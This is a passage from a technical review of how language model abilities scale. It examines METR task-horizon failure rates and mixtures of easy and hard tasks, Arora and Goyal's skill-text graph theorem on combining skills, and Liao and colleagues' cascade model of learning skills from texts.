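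Hamilton (2026) concluded from the same METR data that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. He refitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ sets whether the failure rate is constant (κ = 1), falling (κ below 1) or rising (κ above 1). Every model had κ below 1. Most recent models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Under a Weibull curve the ratio of the horizons is 3.1^(1/κ), which is 6.6 when κ is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio would need a κ of about 0.48, but its fitted κ was similar to that of other models. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that noise might be the cause. Hamilton's curve also fits no better than METR's own, since each is the better fit for seven models.

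### Mixtures of easy and hard tasks

Neither a wide gap between the horizons nor a κ below 1 shows that failure rates fall within a task, because the fitted curves average over many different tasks. Suppose that every task has a constant failure rate, but that 30% of tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and 70% are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Assume also that the mix is the same at every task length. The average success rate at length t, in minutes, is then

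0.3 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−t/600)

This success rate is 80% at 26 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 51 minutes, a ratio of 11. These figures almost exactly match those for Claude Opus 4.5. At 26 minutes the agent fails on more than half of the hard tasks. By two hours it fails on nearly all of them, and the success rate then declines slowly because the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The average failure rate falls with length even though it does not fall for any individual task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

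Mixing tasks with different constant failure rates can only raise the ratio above 3.1. A ratio under 3.1 would therefore be evidence against a constant rate within tasks, but a higher ratio isn't evidence either way. Zhao proves more generally that any curve of the type METR fits, if its ratio is 4 or more, could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks with rising ones. GPT-5 and o3 have ratios just below 4, so a curve of METR's type would require their failure rates to rise within a task, although this depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

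Zhao proposes looking at repeated runs of the same task. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is exp(−2λt), the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The two chances remain equal after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, two runs would both succeed on 27-minute tasks 70% of the time, the same as one run on 54-minute tasks. The task length at which one run does as well as the pair is more than double if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than double if it rises.

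Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, pairing runs launched at different times so that a shared technical fault would not make both fail. For all five of the strongest models on the original suite, the equivalent task was less than twice as long, which points to rising failure rates, contrary to Hamilton's reading. The same was true of three of the five testable models on the newer suite. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks whose human times had been measured rather than estimated, the result was no longer significant for any of the ten strongest models. The result also depends on treating a two-hour task as a one-hour task continued for another hour. The data would look the same if longer tasks were also harder per minute. Zhao suggests running agents on the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

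Mixtures also make an ability appear less suddenly. If a larger model had half-lives c times as long on every task, its success at length t would equal the smaller model's success at length t/c. Going from 10% to 90% success would then take a 22-fold increase in half-life with a single constant rate, but a 160-fold increase with the mixture above. Scores on a benchmark with tasks of mixed difficulty would therefore improve much more gradually than p^n predicts for any one of its tasks.

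### Repairing mistakes

Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. Only wrong decisions that took the agent off every path to a solution counted as mistakes, so these were fairly serious. Recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Coding agents often failed to notice their mistakes by reasoning but recovered anyway, because the feedback exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck.

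If a model repairs a fixed share r of its mistakes, wherever they occur, its chance of success on n steps rises from p^n to (1 − (1 − r)(1 − p))^n, which still falls exponentially with n. With a 1% error rate per step and no repair, a model completes 69 steps half the time. If it repairs 30% of its mistakes, it completes 99. A good exponential fit is therefore not evidence that models never correct themselves, as Ord's early interpretation suggested it was. The shape of the curve would change if the chance of repair depended on where the mistake occurred.

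There is some evidence that an error's effect on the answer depends on where the error occurs and how hard the problem is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tracked what happened after an error in a model's written reasoning. When the error came early, the model carried it into its answer 33.5% of the time, corrected it 29.3% of the time and otherwise bypassed it. Late errors reached the answer only 22.5% of the time, mostly because the model bypassed more of them. Difficulty mattered more than position. Among late errors with three or four steps left, models carried 4.8% into the answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 38.1% on the harder reasoning tasks of BBH.

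In studies that look only at failures, models seem worse at recovering from errors. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems and classified 89% of them as cases in which the model made an early error and then built on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of these runs the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Neither study shows how often models repair their mistakes, because both samples exclude the runs in which they did. Wang and colleagues also cite figures that include successes. When GPT-4 edited code through a program called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After one failed attempt, that rate fell to 57.2%.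 GPT-4 therefore repaired most failed edits, but a first failure was a sign that more were likely.

The system around a model can also repair errors. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, Meyerson and colleagues sampled answers for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand and the errors are independent, a wrong answer wins such a vote about once in a billion moves. The puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of getting them all right is about 99.9% with voting and practically zero without it. Their system, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, made every move correctly.

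The errors were not quite independent even here. More moves got two wrong answers in the first two votes than chance would explain, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these shared errors. The researchers also supplied the strategy, and the puzzle divides into steps that each have one right answer, which few real tasks do. Voting on larger units is less effective. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting in their running-total task. The million-move result shows that p^n depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself, so a change in the surrounding system can produce a leap in ability without any change to the model.

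### The cost of joining steps

The formula assumes that a model that can do each step can also do them in sequence. Press and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the example of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model can answer both single questions but not the combined one. If combining the facts added no difficulty, there would be almost no gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that later studies confirmed the gap but found that its size varies between domains and settings. Studies of models' internal workings found that a model often retrieves the linking fact (John Lennon) correctly, but its later layers don't use it.

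A model may answer a two-hop question correctly because it saw the combined fact in training. Tasks with made-up content avoid this problem. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gave models a list of statements that certain variables are equivalent and asked about pairs of variables. The depth of a question is the number of statements the model has to chain together. A model that answered without reasoning first was wrong 4.4% of the time at depth 1. If joining statements added no difficulty, it would be wrong about 9% of the time at depth 2, but it was wrong 58% of the time, and about 85% at depth 3. Sinha and colleagues found something similar in the running-total task, where models were much more accurate at only looking up numbers or only adding them than at doing both.

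Models that write out their reasoning lose much less accuracy when steps are combined. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the numbers for many words in a single turn, those that had to answer immediately, including some with over 600 billion parameters, could handle at most about six words. With reasoning and a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. For GPT-5, this corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10,000 per word.

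In the test with equivalent variables, reasoning models were wrong only 0.04% of the time at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* attributes this increase to errors that multiply as the chain grows. But when errors are this rare, p^n gives an error rate roughly proportional to depth, or about 0.09% at depth 7. The observed rate instead roughly doubled with each extra step. Longer chains may also be harder to find among the other statements, a difficulty that does not belong to any single step.

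A model that makes extra errors when it joins steps can also improve suddenly by learning to join them better. The model that was wrong 58% of the time at depth 2 was right 95.6% of the time on single statements. If a larger model had the same accuracy on single statements but made no extra errors when joining them, it would be right 91% of the time at depth 2, up from 42%. A developer who tracked only single-step accuracy would see no change before the jump.

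## The skill-text graph of Arora and Goyal

The formula p^n depends on how a model's errors at different steps are related. Arora and Goyal avoid this dependence by making no assumption about where the errors fall. They assume that language mixes skills at random and that the scaling law holds. They then prove that a model with low enough loss must be competent at most skills, and that with further scaling it must become equally competent at most pairs of skills, then most sets of four, and so on.

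### Texts, skills and questions

In this theory, a text is a passage one paragraph to a few pages long, and understanding it requires exactly k skills. "Nature" creates each text by drawing k skills independently at random from a long list and turning them into a passage by some unknown process. The skill-text graph links each text to its k skills. With 10,000 skills and k = 8, each skill is linked to about one text in 1,250.

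Arora and Goyal justify the random draws with Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The hardest part is working out whom "they" refers to, but a reader must also understand "because" and know something about councilmen and permits. Other texts with an ambiguous pronoun describe different situations, so understanding them takes the same skill combined with different ones.

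Comprehension is measured with cloze questions, which a second unknown process inserts into the texts at test time. These are simple multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?" with two possible answers. The model has to choose the answer but not predict the question. The training texts contain no such questions.

A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill on which it answers correctly. Its competence on a combination of k' skills is the same share among texts that require all of them. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, even if the model lacks only one. Arora and Goyal call this rule conservative, since it can only understate what a model knows. With this rule, they also do not have to specify what combining skills involves.

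Arora and Goyal connect competence to training by assuming that a model's average loss on the questions matches its excess loss on ordinary text to within a small factor, such as 1.1. They call this the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption. They count a text as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2, so if the average loss per text is δ, the share of failed texts, θ, is at most 2δ. Scaling up a model lowers δ and therefore the upper limit on θ, the theory's control variable.

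### Why the errors may fall on any texts

Suppose that a model fails 10% of texts and that all skills are equally common. Every text has the same number of links, so the failure rate averaged over all skills is also 10%. But the rates for individual skills can be far from this average. For example, the model might fail nearly every text that involves irony and do well on the rest.

Arora and Goyal can't rule this out, because they know nothing about how nature produces the texts and questions. The model has also trained on texts from the same collection, so the texts it fails will depend on the structure of the graph. They therefore allow the failures to be any set of texts of the right size, including the set that does the most damage to some group of skills.

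Random mixing limits how far this opponent can concentrate failures on chosen skills. If the target is a particular fifth of the skills, a text that needs eight skills needs 1.6 from the target on average, and only about 1% of such texts need five or more. Failed texts therefore mostly affect skills outside the target.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 8 turns this into a guarantee with four quantities. θ is the share of texts that the model fails, and k is the number of skills per text. α is the share of skills that the guarantee leaves out. β, which is greater than 1, is how many times the average failure rate the remaining skills may reach. In simplified form, the condition is

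H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ‖α)

If it holds, then whichever texts the model fails, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have at most a share βθ of their texts among the failures. H and D are standard quantities from information theory:

H(θ) = θ log₂(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log₂(1/(1 − θ))

D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

H(θ) measures the number of ways to choose the failed texts. D(a‖b) measures how unlikely a share a is when the expected share is b, and it is zero when a = b.

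The proof counts the ways the guarantee could break. There are N₁ texts and far fewer skills. The guarantee breaks if some group containing a share α of the skills has more than a share βθ of its texts among the failures. The failed texts have kθN₁ links in total, and more than a share αβ of these would have to go to that group, although it contains only a share α of the skills.

For one fixed set of failed texts and one fixed group of skills, each link lands in the group with probability α. The chance that a share αβ of the links lands there is about 2^(−kθN₁·D(αβ‖α)). There are about 2^(H(θ)N₁) ways to choose the failed texts. The number of ways to choose the group hardly matters, because there are so few skills compared with texts. The expected number of cases that break the guarantee is therefore about

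2^(N₁ · [H(θ) − kθ·D(αβ‖α)])

When the condition holds, the bracket is negative and this number is practically zero for large N₁. A random graph then almost certainly contains no such case, so none of the opponent's enormous number of choices works.

For example, if θ = 0.1 and k = 8, then H(θ) is 0.469 and kθ is 0.8, so D must be greater than 0.586. With α = 0.2, D passes this threshold when αβ passes 0.613, or when β is about 3.07. At least 80% of skills then fail on at most about 31% of their texts. Markov's inequality, which uses only the 10% average failure rate, would allow up to 33% of skills to do worse than that. Random mixing lowers this limit to 20%, a modest improvement.

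The theorem's premises support a bound of 23%, and the 31% it gives reflects slack in the proof. For any fifth of the skills, the number of a text's eight skills that belong to that fifth follows a binomial distribution. The 10% of texts whose failure would affect these skills most are those with the highest counts, mostly 3 and 4. If the model failed exactly those texts, it would fail an average of 23% of the texts for each skill in that fifth. So for at least 80% of skills, the model must fail at most 23% of the skill's texts.

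The guarantee gets stronger as k grows. With θ and α as above, the 31% becomes 40% for k = 4 and 24% for k = 16, and for k = 2 no value of β satisfies the condition. Arora and Goyal interpret k as the complexity of a text, which would be higher for a college textbook than for a primary school reading book. They predict that complex texts teach skills more effectively, provided that loss falls equally fast on both kinds. They know of no scaling-law study that tests this.

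Arora and Goyal also extend the theorem to skills and texts that differ in frequency. The guarantee then covers 80% of skills, weighted by how often texts use them. The extension doesn't assume equal frequencies, as the simplest random-graph threshold does, but many rare skills can fall in the 20% that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### From single skills to combinations

The claim about combinations comes from applying Theorem 8 to bundles of k' randomly chosen texts. A bundle counts as failed if the model fails any text in it, so a model that fails a share θ/k' of texts fails at most a share θ of bundles. Each bundle needs k'k randomly drawn skills, which can be divided into k groups of k' skills. Treating each group as a single composite skill gives every bundle k links to composite skills. The share of failed bundles is still at most θ, so the theorem applies unchanged.

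Cutting the loss by a factor of k' therefore gives k'-tuples of skills the guarantee that single skills had before. Since a tenfold scale-up roughly halves the excess loss, it roughly doubles the size of the combinations that the guarantee covers. The table shows this for k = 8. Each entry is an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for at least 80% of the skills or combinations, and each row is about a tenfold scale-up from the row above.

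| Share of texts failed (θ) | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 98% | no guarantee |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a sevenfold scale-up is enough for each doubling.

Multiplying per-step accuracies leads to the same trade-off, since halving the error per step doubles the length of task a model can do with the same overall accuracy. Arora and Goyal's version doesn't require errors to be independent, because the chance of an error somewhere in a bundle of texts is never more than the sum of the chances of an error in each text. But it gives only a lower bound on competence, and they say the actual gains could be higher.

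The bundles weaken the claim, however, because the texts in a bundle are unrelated. The pair "irony and causation" may combine irony from one passage with causation from another. With k = 8 and random grouping, 8 out of 15 pairs are split between two passages. For sets of eight skills, a bundle has eight passages and 64 skills, and the chance that a random group of eight skills comes from a single passage is less than one in 500 million. Almost every 8-tuple in the result therefore draws on several passages. A model that reads each of these passages correctly hasn't shown that it can use eight skills together.

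Under Arora and Goyal's original definition, competence on a k'-tuple comes from single texts that require all k' skills, and combinations need no scaling to catch up with single skills. A failed text counts once against each of its skills and once against each of its pairs, so the average failure rate is θ for single skills, for pairs and for every combination up to size k. A text that tests one skill already requires k − 1 others, so competence on combinations keeps up with competence on single skills largely as a consequence of the definitions.

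The guarantee about the spread of failures is weaker for combinations of skills within one text. A text with eight skills can be split into only four non-overlapping pairs, so k is effectively 4. With θ = 0.1, at least 80% of pairs fail on at most 40% of their texts, compared with 31% for single skills. For sets of four skills, k is effectively 2, and the theorem gives no guarantee that covers 80% of the sets.

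### Counting the combinations a model has never seen

Arora and Goyal use the doubling rule to extend their argument about unseen combinations to much larger sets of skills. Their example has 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10^10 tokens, about the scale of GPT-2, that is already good at single skills. After three tenfold scale-ups, a model trained on 10^13 tokens would be proficient in most 8-tuples of skills. There are (10^4)^8 = 10^32 possible 8-tuples, or about 2.5 × 10^27 if the order doesn't matter. Even if every training token displayed a new combination, the model would have seen a negligible share of them.

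In a December 2023 talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora presented this kind of count as an answer to the view that language models are "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and colleagues used the phrase in a 2021 paper to describe systems that stitch together text they have seen without reference to its meaning. Arora and Goyal compare the situation to Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus", the observation that children learn more about language than the sentences they hear could teach them.

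The argument from this count depends on the assumption of random mixing. If each text draws eight skills at random from 10,000, then almost every new text needs a set of eight that never occurred in training, and any model that understands new texts must be generalising to new combinations. This follows without any theorem about graphs. If texts instead reuse a limited stock of familiar combinations, most of the 10^32 never occur in the test texts either, and good performance on those texts doesn't show that the model could handle the missing combinations.

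### Gradual gains without a threshold

This theory has no sudden jumps, because the skill-text graph stays the same as the model improves and scaling only reduces the number of failed texts. In the table, the limit on the failure rate of single skills falls from 56% to 31%, then 16%, then 9%, roughly halving with each tenfold scale-up.

Arora and Goyal say that their analysis applies only once θ falls below 1, which they associate with the first signs of improvement on tasks. With k = 8, the guarantee for 80% of skills becomes nontrivial when θ is about 0.41. This threshold comes from the proof, and the average competence, 1 − θ, rises smoothly through it.

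The theorem uses random graphs to show that failures can't concentrate on too many skills. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (January 2024) instead suggests that random graphs could model the behaviour of language models because they have sudden transitions. Other researchers did build models with a threshold. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), for example, a task becomes possible when its skills belong to a giant component.

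The theory therefore can't explain GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition, and it wasn't meant to. It predicts how much scaling a model needs to go from combining some number of skills to combining twice as many, but it doesn't predict a sharp rise at any particular scale.

### Whether wrong answers track loss

*Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* (Chen and Arora, 2024), a set of slides for a Princeton course, illustrates the intuition behind the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption with a glass that falls off a table onto a marble floor. People expect the next word to be "shattered" with probability 7/8 and "bounced" with probability 1/8, while a model with poor understanding swaps these probabilities. Its excess loss on that word is 0.75 × log₂ 7, or about 2.1 bits. A model whose average excess loss is low can't make many mistakes like this.

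According to the slides, the average is below 0.1 for models with more than a billion parameters and 64 billion tokens of training data. This would limit such mistakes to about one word in twenty. But at these sizes the Chinchilla constants give an excess loss of 0.70, or 1.0 bits, which would allow a mistake as bad as the one about the glass on nearly half of all words.

The size of the excess loss also affects what Theorem 8 can guarantee for real models. Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.227 allows θ to be as high as 45%. With k = 8, the theorem then guarantees nothing for 80% of skills, and the direct worst-case calculation guarantees only that these skills fail on at most 74% of their texts. After two more tenfold scale-ups, the theorem would limit the failure rate to about a third. The doubling rule doesn't depend on these numbers, but knowing that pairs will get the guarantee single skills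 have now isn't very informative if that guarantee is empty.

Arora and Goyal offer their Theorem 3 in support of the assumption. If the excess loss at one place in a text is ε, there is a two-option question that the model answers wrongly with probability at most √(2ε). The question is whether the next word belongs to one list of words or another, where the lists are the ones on which the model and human writers disagree most. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that such questions are fairly artificial.

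The square root is also a problem, because if errors fell in proportion to √ε, halving the excess loss would reduce them by only 29%, and doubling the size of the combinations would take a hundredfold scale-up instead of a tenfold one. Since √(2ε) is an upper limit, errors could fall faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The assumption is hard to test directly because the unknown process that writes the questions may tailor them to the model. Researchers have instead compared loss with benchmark scores, and some of the results are encouraging. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares different models' scores with the number of bits each model needs per character of text, another way of expressing loss. The correlation was −0.95 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, −0.89 on MMLU and −0.88 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

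*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a related finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when their sizes and architectures differ.

On individual tasks, loss is often a poor predictor of performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped or showed no clear trend. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Models trained on one collection of web text looked better at answering questions in a conversation than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead.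 *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) cites work in which accuracy stays at chance until the loss reaches an "emergent" level.

These findings can all be true. Two models with the same loss may have the same ability even if ability doesn't rise in step with falling loss. The assumption also concerns an average over questions about all kinds of text, and benchmarks are a small and unusual sample of those questions. The results on single tasks therefore don't refute the assumption, but they show that nobody can apply it to individual tasks, as a developer worried about one particular ability would need to.

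The average loss also doesn't show which skills a model has. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the training of nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Theorem 8 covers 80% of skills without identifying which ones, so it can't predict an order like this, beyond the general expectation that frequent skills come before rare ones.

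### Whether texts draw skills at random

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of random mixing. If skills instead came in fixed blocks of eight and each text drew on a single block, every text would still need eight skills, but k would effectively be 1 in the theorem. A model could fail every text for a tenth of the blocks, and it would then fail 100% of the time on the skills in those blocks. There would also be far fewer combinations, because 10,000 skills would form only 1,250 blocks, and the model would have seen all of them in training.

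Real texts probably lie somewhere in between. Knowledge of permits and knowledge of councilmen occur together much more often than knowledge of permits and knowledge of enzymes. The example of the ambiguous pronoun shows that one general skill occurs with a variety of other skills, but not that those other skills are independent of each other.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that skill combinations follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. They tagged instructions with the skills each one requires and grouped skills that often occur together. Models trained on examples they created from related skills mostly did better than models trained on random pairings. On a test of complex instructions, an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.3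 after training on related skills and 30.8 after training on random pairings. This is only indirect evidence against random mixing, because instructions are not web text and the researchers cite the long tail as a known fact without measuring it in ordinary text.

Arora and Goyal partly allow for grouping. In the full version of the theory, language consists of several clusters of texts, such as everyday writing, finance and mathematics, and the mixing is random within each cluster. The theorem then applies to each cluster separately, but they say they can't predict how fast the loss falls within a given cluster. Mathematics makes up a small part of all text, so the total loss can halve while the loss on mathematics barely changes or falls much faster. Most well-known examples of emergent abilities, including addition, would belong to small clusters.

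### The scaling law and the training distribution

Arora and Goyal take it as an empirical fact that loss on new text falls with scale, as the scaling law describes, and derive statements about skills from this. They therefore don't need to analyse how training works, but their theory also doesn't explain why models generalise.

Lourie and colleagues found that the law holds even for models with 4 million parameters, but only when the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training, are tuned carefully. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The halving with each tenfold scale-up therefore describes a series of well-tuned models, and a series that includes badly tuned small models could improve faster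 or more slowly.

The guarantees also hold only for texts from the distribution on which the model trained, so they don't cover an unfamiliar kind of text, even if it calls for familiar skills. They apply to answering questions about a text, not to writing one, since Arora and Goyal leave generation and dialogue to future work. The best-known test of the theory, *Skill-Mix* (2023), asks models to write a short text that displays several randomly chosen skills. The doubling rule as proved doesn't apply to that task, although Chen and Arora say that Skill-Mix "verified" it.

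### What counts as a skill

Arora and Goyal never define a skill, and they regard this as a strength because it lets the theory apply to code or images as well as prose. Other researchers have had to interpret the term themselves, and their interpretations differ. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) attributes to Arora and Goyal the view that skills are procedural knowledge, such as arithmetic or logical reasoning, as opposed to factual knowledge. But in Arora and Goyal's own example, knowledge about councilmen and demonstrators counts as a skill.

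*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) defines a skill by the datasets that measure it and acknowledges that which skill a dataset measures is debatable. It starts from the suspicion that knowledge and coding scale differently, with one perhaps gaining more from extra data and the other from extra parameters. If so, a single share of failed texts, falling at a single rate, is a poor summary of a model's progress.

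Without a definition of a skill, k also has no definite value, yet the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on it. Splitting skills more finely can increase k. For example, splitting "arithmetic" into addition and multiplication adds a skill to many texts and seems to improve the guarantee, although the model has not changed. But skills split this way tend to occur together, which violates the assumption that skills are drawn independently. The guarantee therefore depends on how many independent skills a text needs, and nobody has measured this for real text.

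### The authors' caveats and the reception

Arora and Goyal acknowledge that many skills and combinations may never be learned, and that a model may misapply the skills it does learn on some texts. They also think their theory may underestimate the rate of progress, because it leaves out any contribution from the network's internal workings. They see its main use as identifying which kinds of emergence should not be surprising, so that researchers can concentrate on abilities that statistics alone doesn't explain, which they suggest would be of interest for AI alignment.

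The early reception was enthusiastic. In Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the work "the most rigorous method I have seen" for showing that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, said that the assumptions were "not crazy by any means". Bender declined to comment, citing a lack of time. Hinton was praising the demonstration that GPT-4 can write texts combining skills and topics that almost certainly never occurred together in its training data. That evidence comes from Skill-Mix and doesn't depend on the theorem.

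Most criticism has come from researchers with other aims, such as predicting benchmark scores or creating better training data, and it concerns the theorem's premises more than its mathematics. The theorem is correct for texts that mix skills at random, but it is still uncertain how closely real text resembles such mixtures and how many independent skills a typical passage needs.

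## A cascade in learning skills from texts

Arora and Goyal assume that a model's loss falls according to a scaling law, and their theory has no threshold. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps their skill-text graph but replaces the scaling law with a rule for learning. The learner acquires a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill that the text requires, so each new skill makes more texts useful. Once the number of texts per skill passes a threshold, learning cascades until the learner knows almost every skill.

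### The rule in a small example

The learner goes through all the training texts in parallel, round after round, until it learns nothing new in a round. It understands a text if it knows all the skills that the text requires.

Suppose there are four skills, A, B, C and D, and four texts. One text requires only A, one requires A and B, one requires B, C and D, and one requires C and D. In the first round the learner gets A from the first text. In the second round it gets B, which is now the only unknown skill in the text that also requires A. The other two texts each still have two unknown skills, C and D, so learning stops at two skills out of four. Now add a fifth text that requires A and C. In the second round the learner gets both B and C, and in the third it gets D, so the extra text doubles the number of skills learned.

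Liao and colleagues took this procedure from communications engineering. A low-density parity-check code protects a message by adding checks, each requiring a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. If some bits are lost, the decoder finds a check with exactly one missing bit, works out that bit from the others, and repeats. As *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* explains, for a given type of code, decoding fails above a definite share of missing bits, because every remaining check has at least two gaps. In the learning model, skills correspond to bits and texts to checks, and every skill is missing at the start. Engineers choose their checks so that decoding runs to the end, but nobody chose the texts of a language for that purpose.

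### The recursion and its thresholds

Let c be the average number of skills per text and R the ratio of training texts to skills. The number of skills in a text follows a Poisson distribution, and each link from a text is equally likely to go to any skill, so a skill occurs in cR texts on average. Let q be the share of skills that the learner has not learned.

Take one skill and one text that requires it. The text's other skills include cq unlearned ones on average, and the chance that there are none is exp(−cq). This is the chance that the text can teach the skill. Of the skill's cR texts, an average of cR·exp(−cq) can therefore teach it, and the skill stays unlearned only if that number turns out to be zero. This gives

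q = exp(−cR · exp(−cq))

A new text also contains cq unlearned skills on average, and the learner fails to understand it if it contains any, so

test error = 1 − exp(−cq)

Starting with q = 1 and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side gives the point where learning ends. Each repetition is one round of training.

With c = 3 and R = 0.8, the learner acquires 11% of the skills in the first round and stalls at 19%, with a test error of 0.91. With 50% more texts (R = 1.2), it acquires 16% in the first round, has 42% after five rounds and 70% after ten, and ends with 96% and a test error of 0.12.

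Liao and colleagues read the thresholds off plots of the test error. Solving for the point where the stalled solution disappears gives nearly the same thresholds, as well as the size of the jump.

| Skills per text (c) | Threshold in texts per skill, as reported | Threshold, solved exactly | Test error just below | Test error just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.04 | 80% | 26% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 94% | 1.2% |
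| 5 | 2.5 | 2.46 | 98% | below 0.01% |

Liao and colleagues only outline a proof that the recursion describes large random graphs, but the learning rule had already been studied as pure mathematics. In *Structure of large random hypergraphs*, Darling and Norris (2005) proved limit formulae for networks whose links can join any number of nodes, under the same rule that a node becomes known when all the other nodes on one of its links are known. *Continuous and discontinuous phase transitions in hypergraph processes* shows that exactly at a jump, the share of known nodes takes its value from before or after the jump, each with probability one half. At the jump for c = 3, learners with equally large random sets of texts would therefore be as likely to stall at 46% of the skills as to reach 90%.

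### Why texts with few skills give no jump

A jump occurs only if c is greater than e, about 2.72. It depends on the share of useful texts, which are those with exactly one unlearned skill. If texts contain x unlearned skills on average, this share is x·exp(−x), which is highest at x = 1. With c = 5, only 3% of texts are useful at the start, but the share rises to 37% as the learner progresses, so learning accelerates. With c at or below 1, the share can only fall. With c between 1 and e, learning accelerates somewhat, but not enough for a jump. With c = 2, for example, the test error falls steeply but continuously, from 0.81 at R = 0.5 to 0.57 at R = 1 and 0.14 at R = 1.5.

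If no text requires more than two skills, the cascade reduces to ordinary connectedness. *Critical random hypergraphs* notes that in this case a node becomes known exactly when a chain of links connects it to a node known from the start. The share of skills learned then grows continuously, like the giant component of a random graph.

For larger c, the threshold rises fast, to about 18 texts per skill at c = 8 and 86 at c = 10. Arora and Goyal predict the opposite, that complex texts teach skills more effectively. Training models on simple and complex texts could distinguish the two theories, but this would require a way to count the skills in a text.

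### A learner that handles two unknown skills

A more capable learner might be able to learn from a text with two unknown skills. The chance that a text can teach a given skill is then exp(−cq)·(1 + cq), since one of the other skills may also be unknown. Liao and colleagues report that the threshold falls from 1.5 to about 0.5 texts per skill for c = 4, and from 2.5 to about 0.6 for c = 5.

Solving the equation gives a slightly different result, with the jump at about 0.53 for c = 5. For c = 4 there is no jump, only a steep slope, because a jump requires more than 4.2 skills per text for this learner. Better learners therefore need less data and learn more smoothly on texts of the same complexity.

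### Basic and specialised skills

Developers often train a general model first and then fine-tune it by continuing its training on specialised texts. In Liao and colleagues' version, each specialised skill has a random number of basic skills as prerequisites. The learner can acquire a specialised skill only if the general model has all of its prerequisites, and it learns nothing from a specialised text if the general model lacks a prerequisite for any skill in that text. The one-unknown-skill rule applies to the remaining texts.

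The cascade produces two thresholds. Liao and colleagues work through a case with three skills per text in both stages and an average of three prerequisites per specialised skill. In this case, error on specialised texts is low only if there is more than about one basic text per basic skill and more than about one specialised text per specialised skill.

Extra fine-tuning data can't make up for missing basic skills. At R = 0.8, only 9% of the specialised skills have all their prerequisites. At R = 1.2, the general model has 96% of the basic skills, but 30% of the specialised texts still involve a skill with a missing prerequisite, so the error on specialised texts can't fall below 30%.

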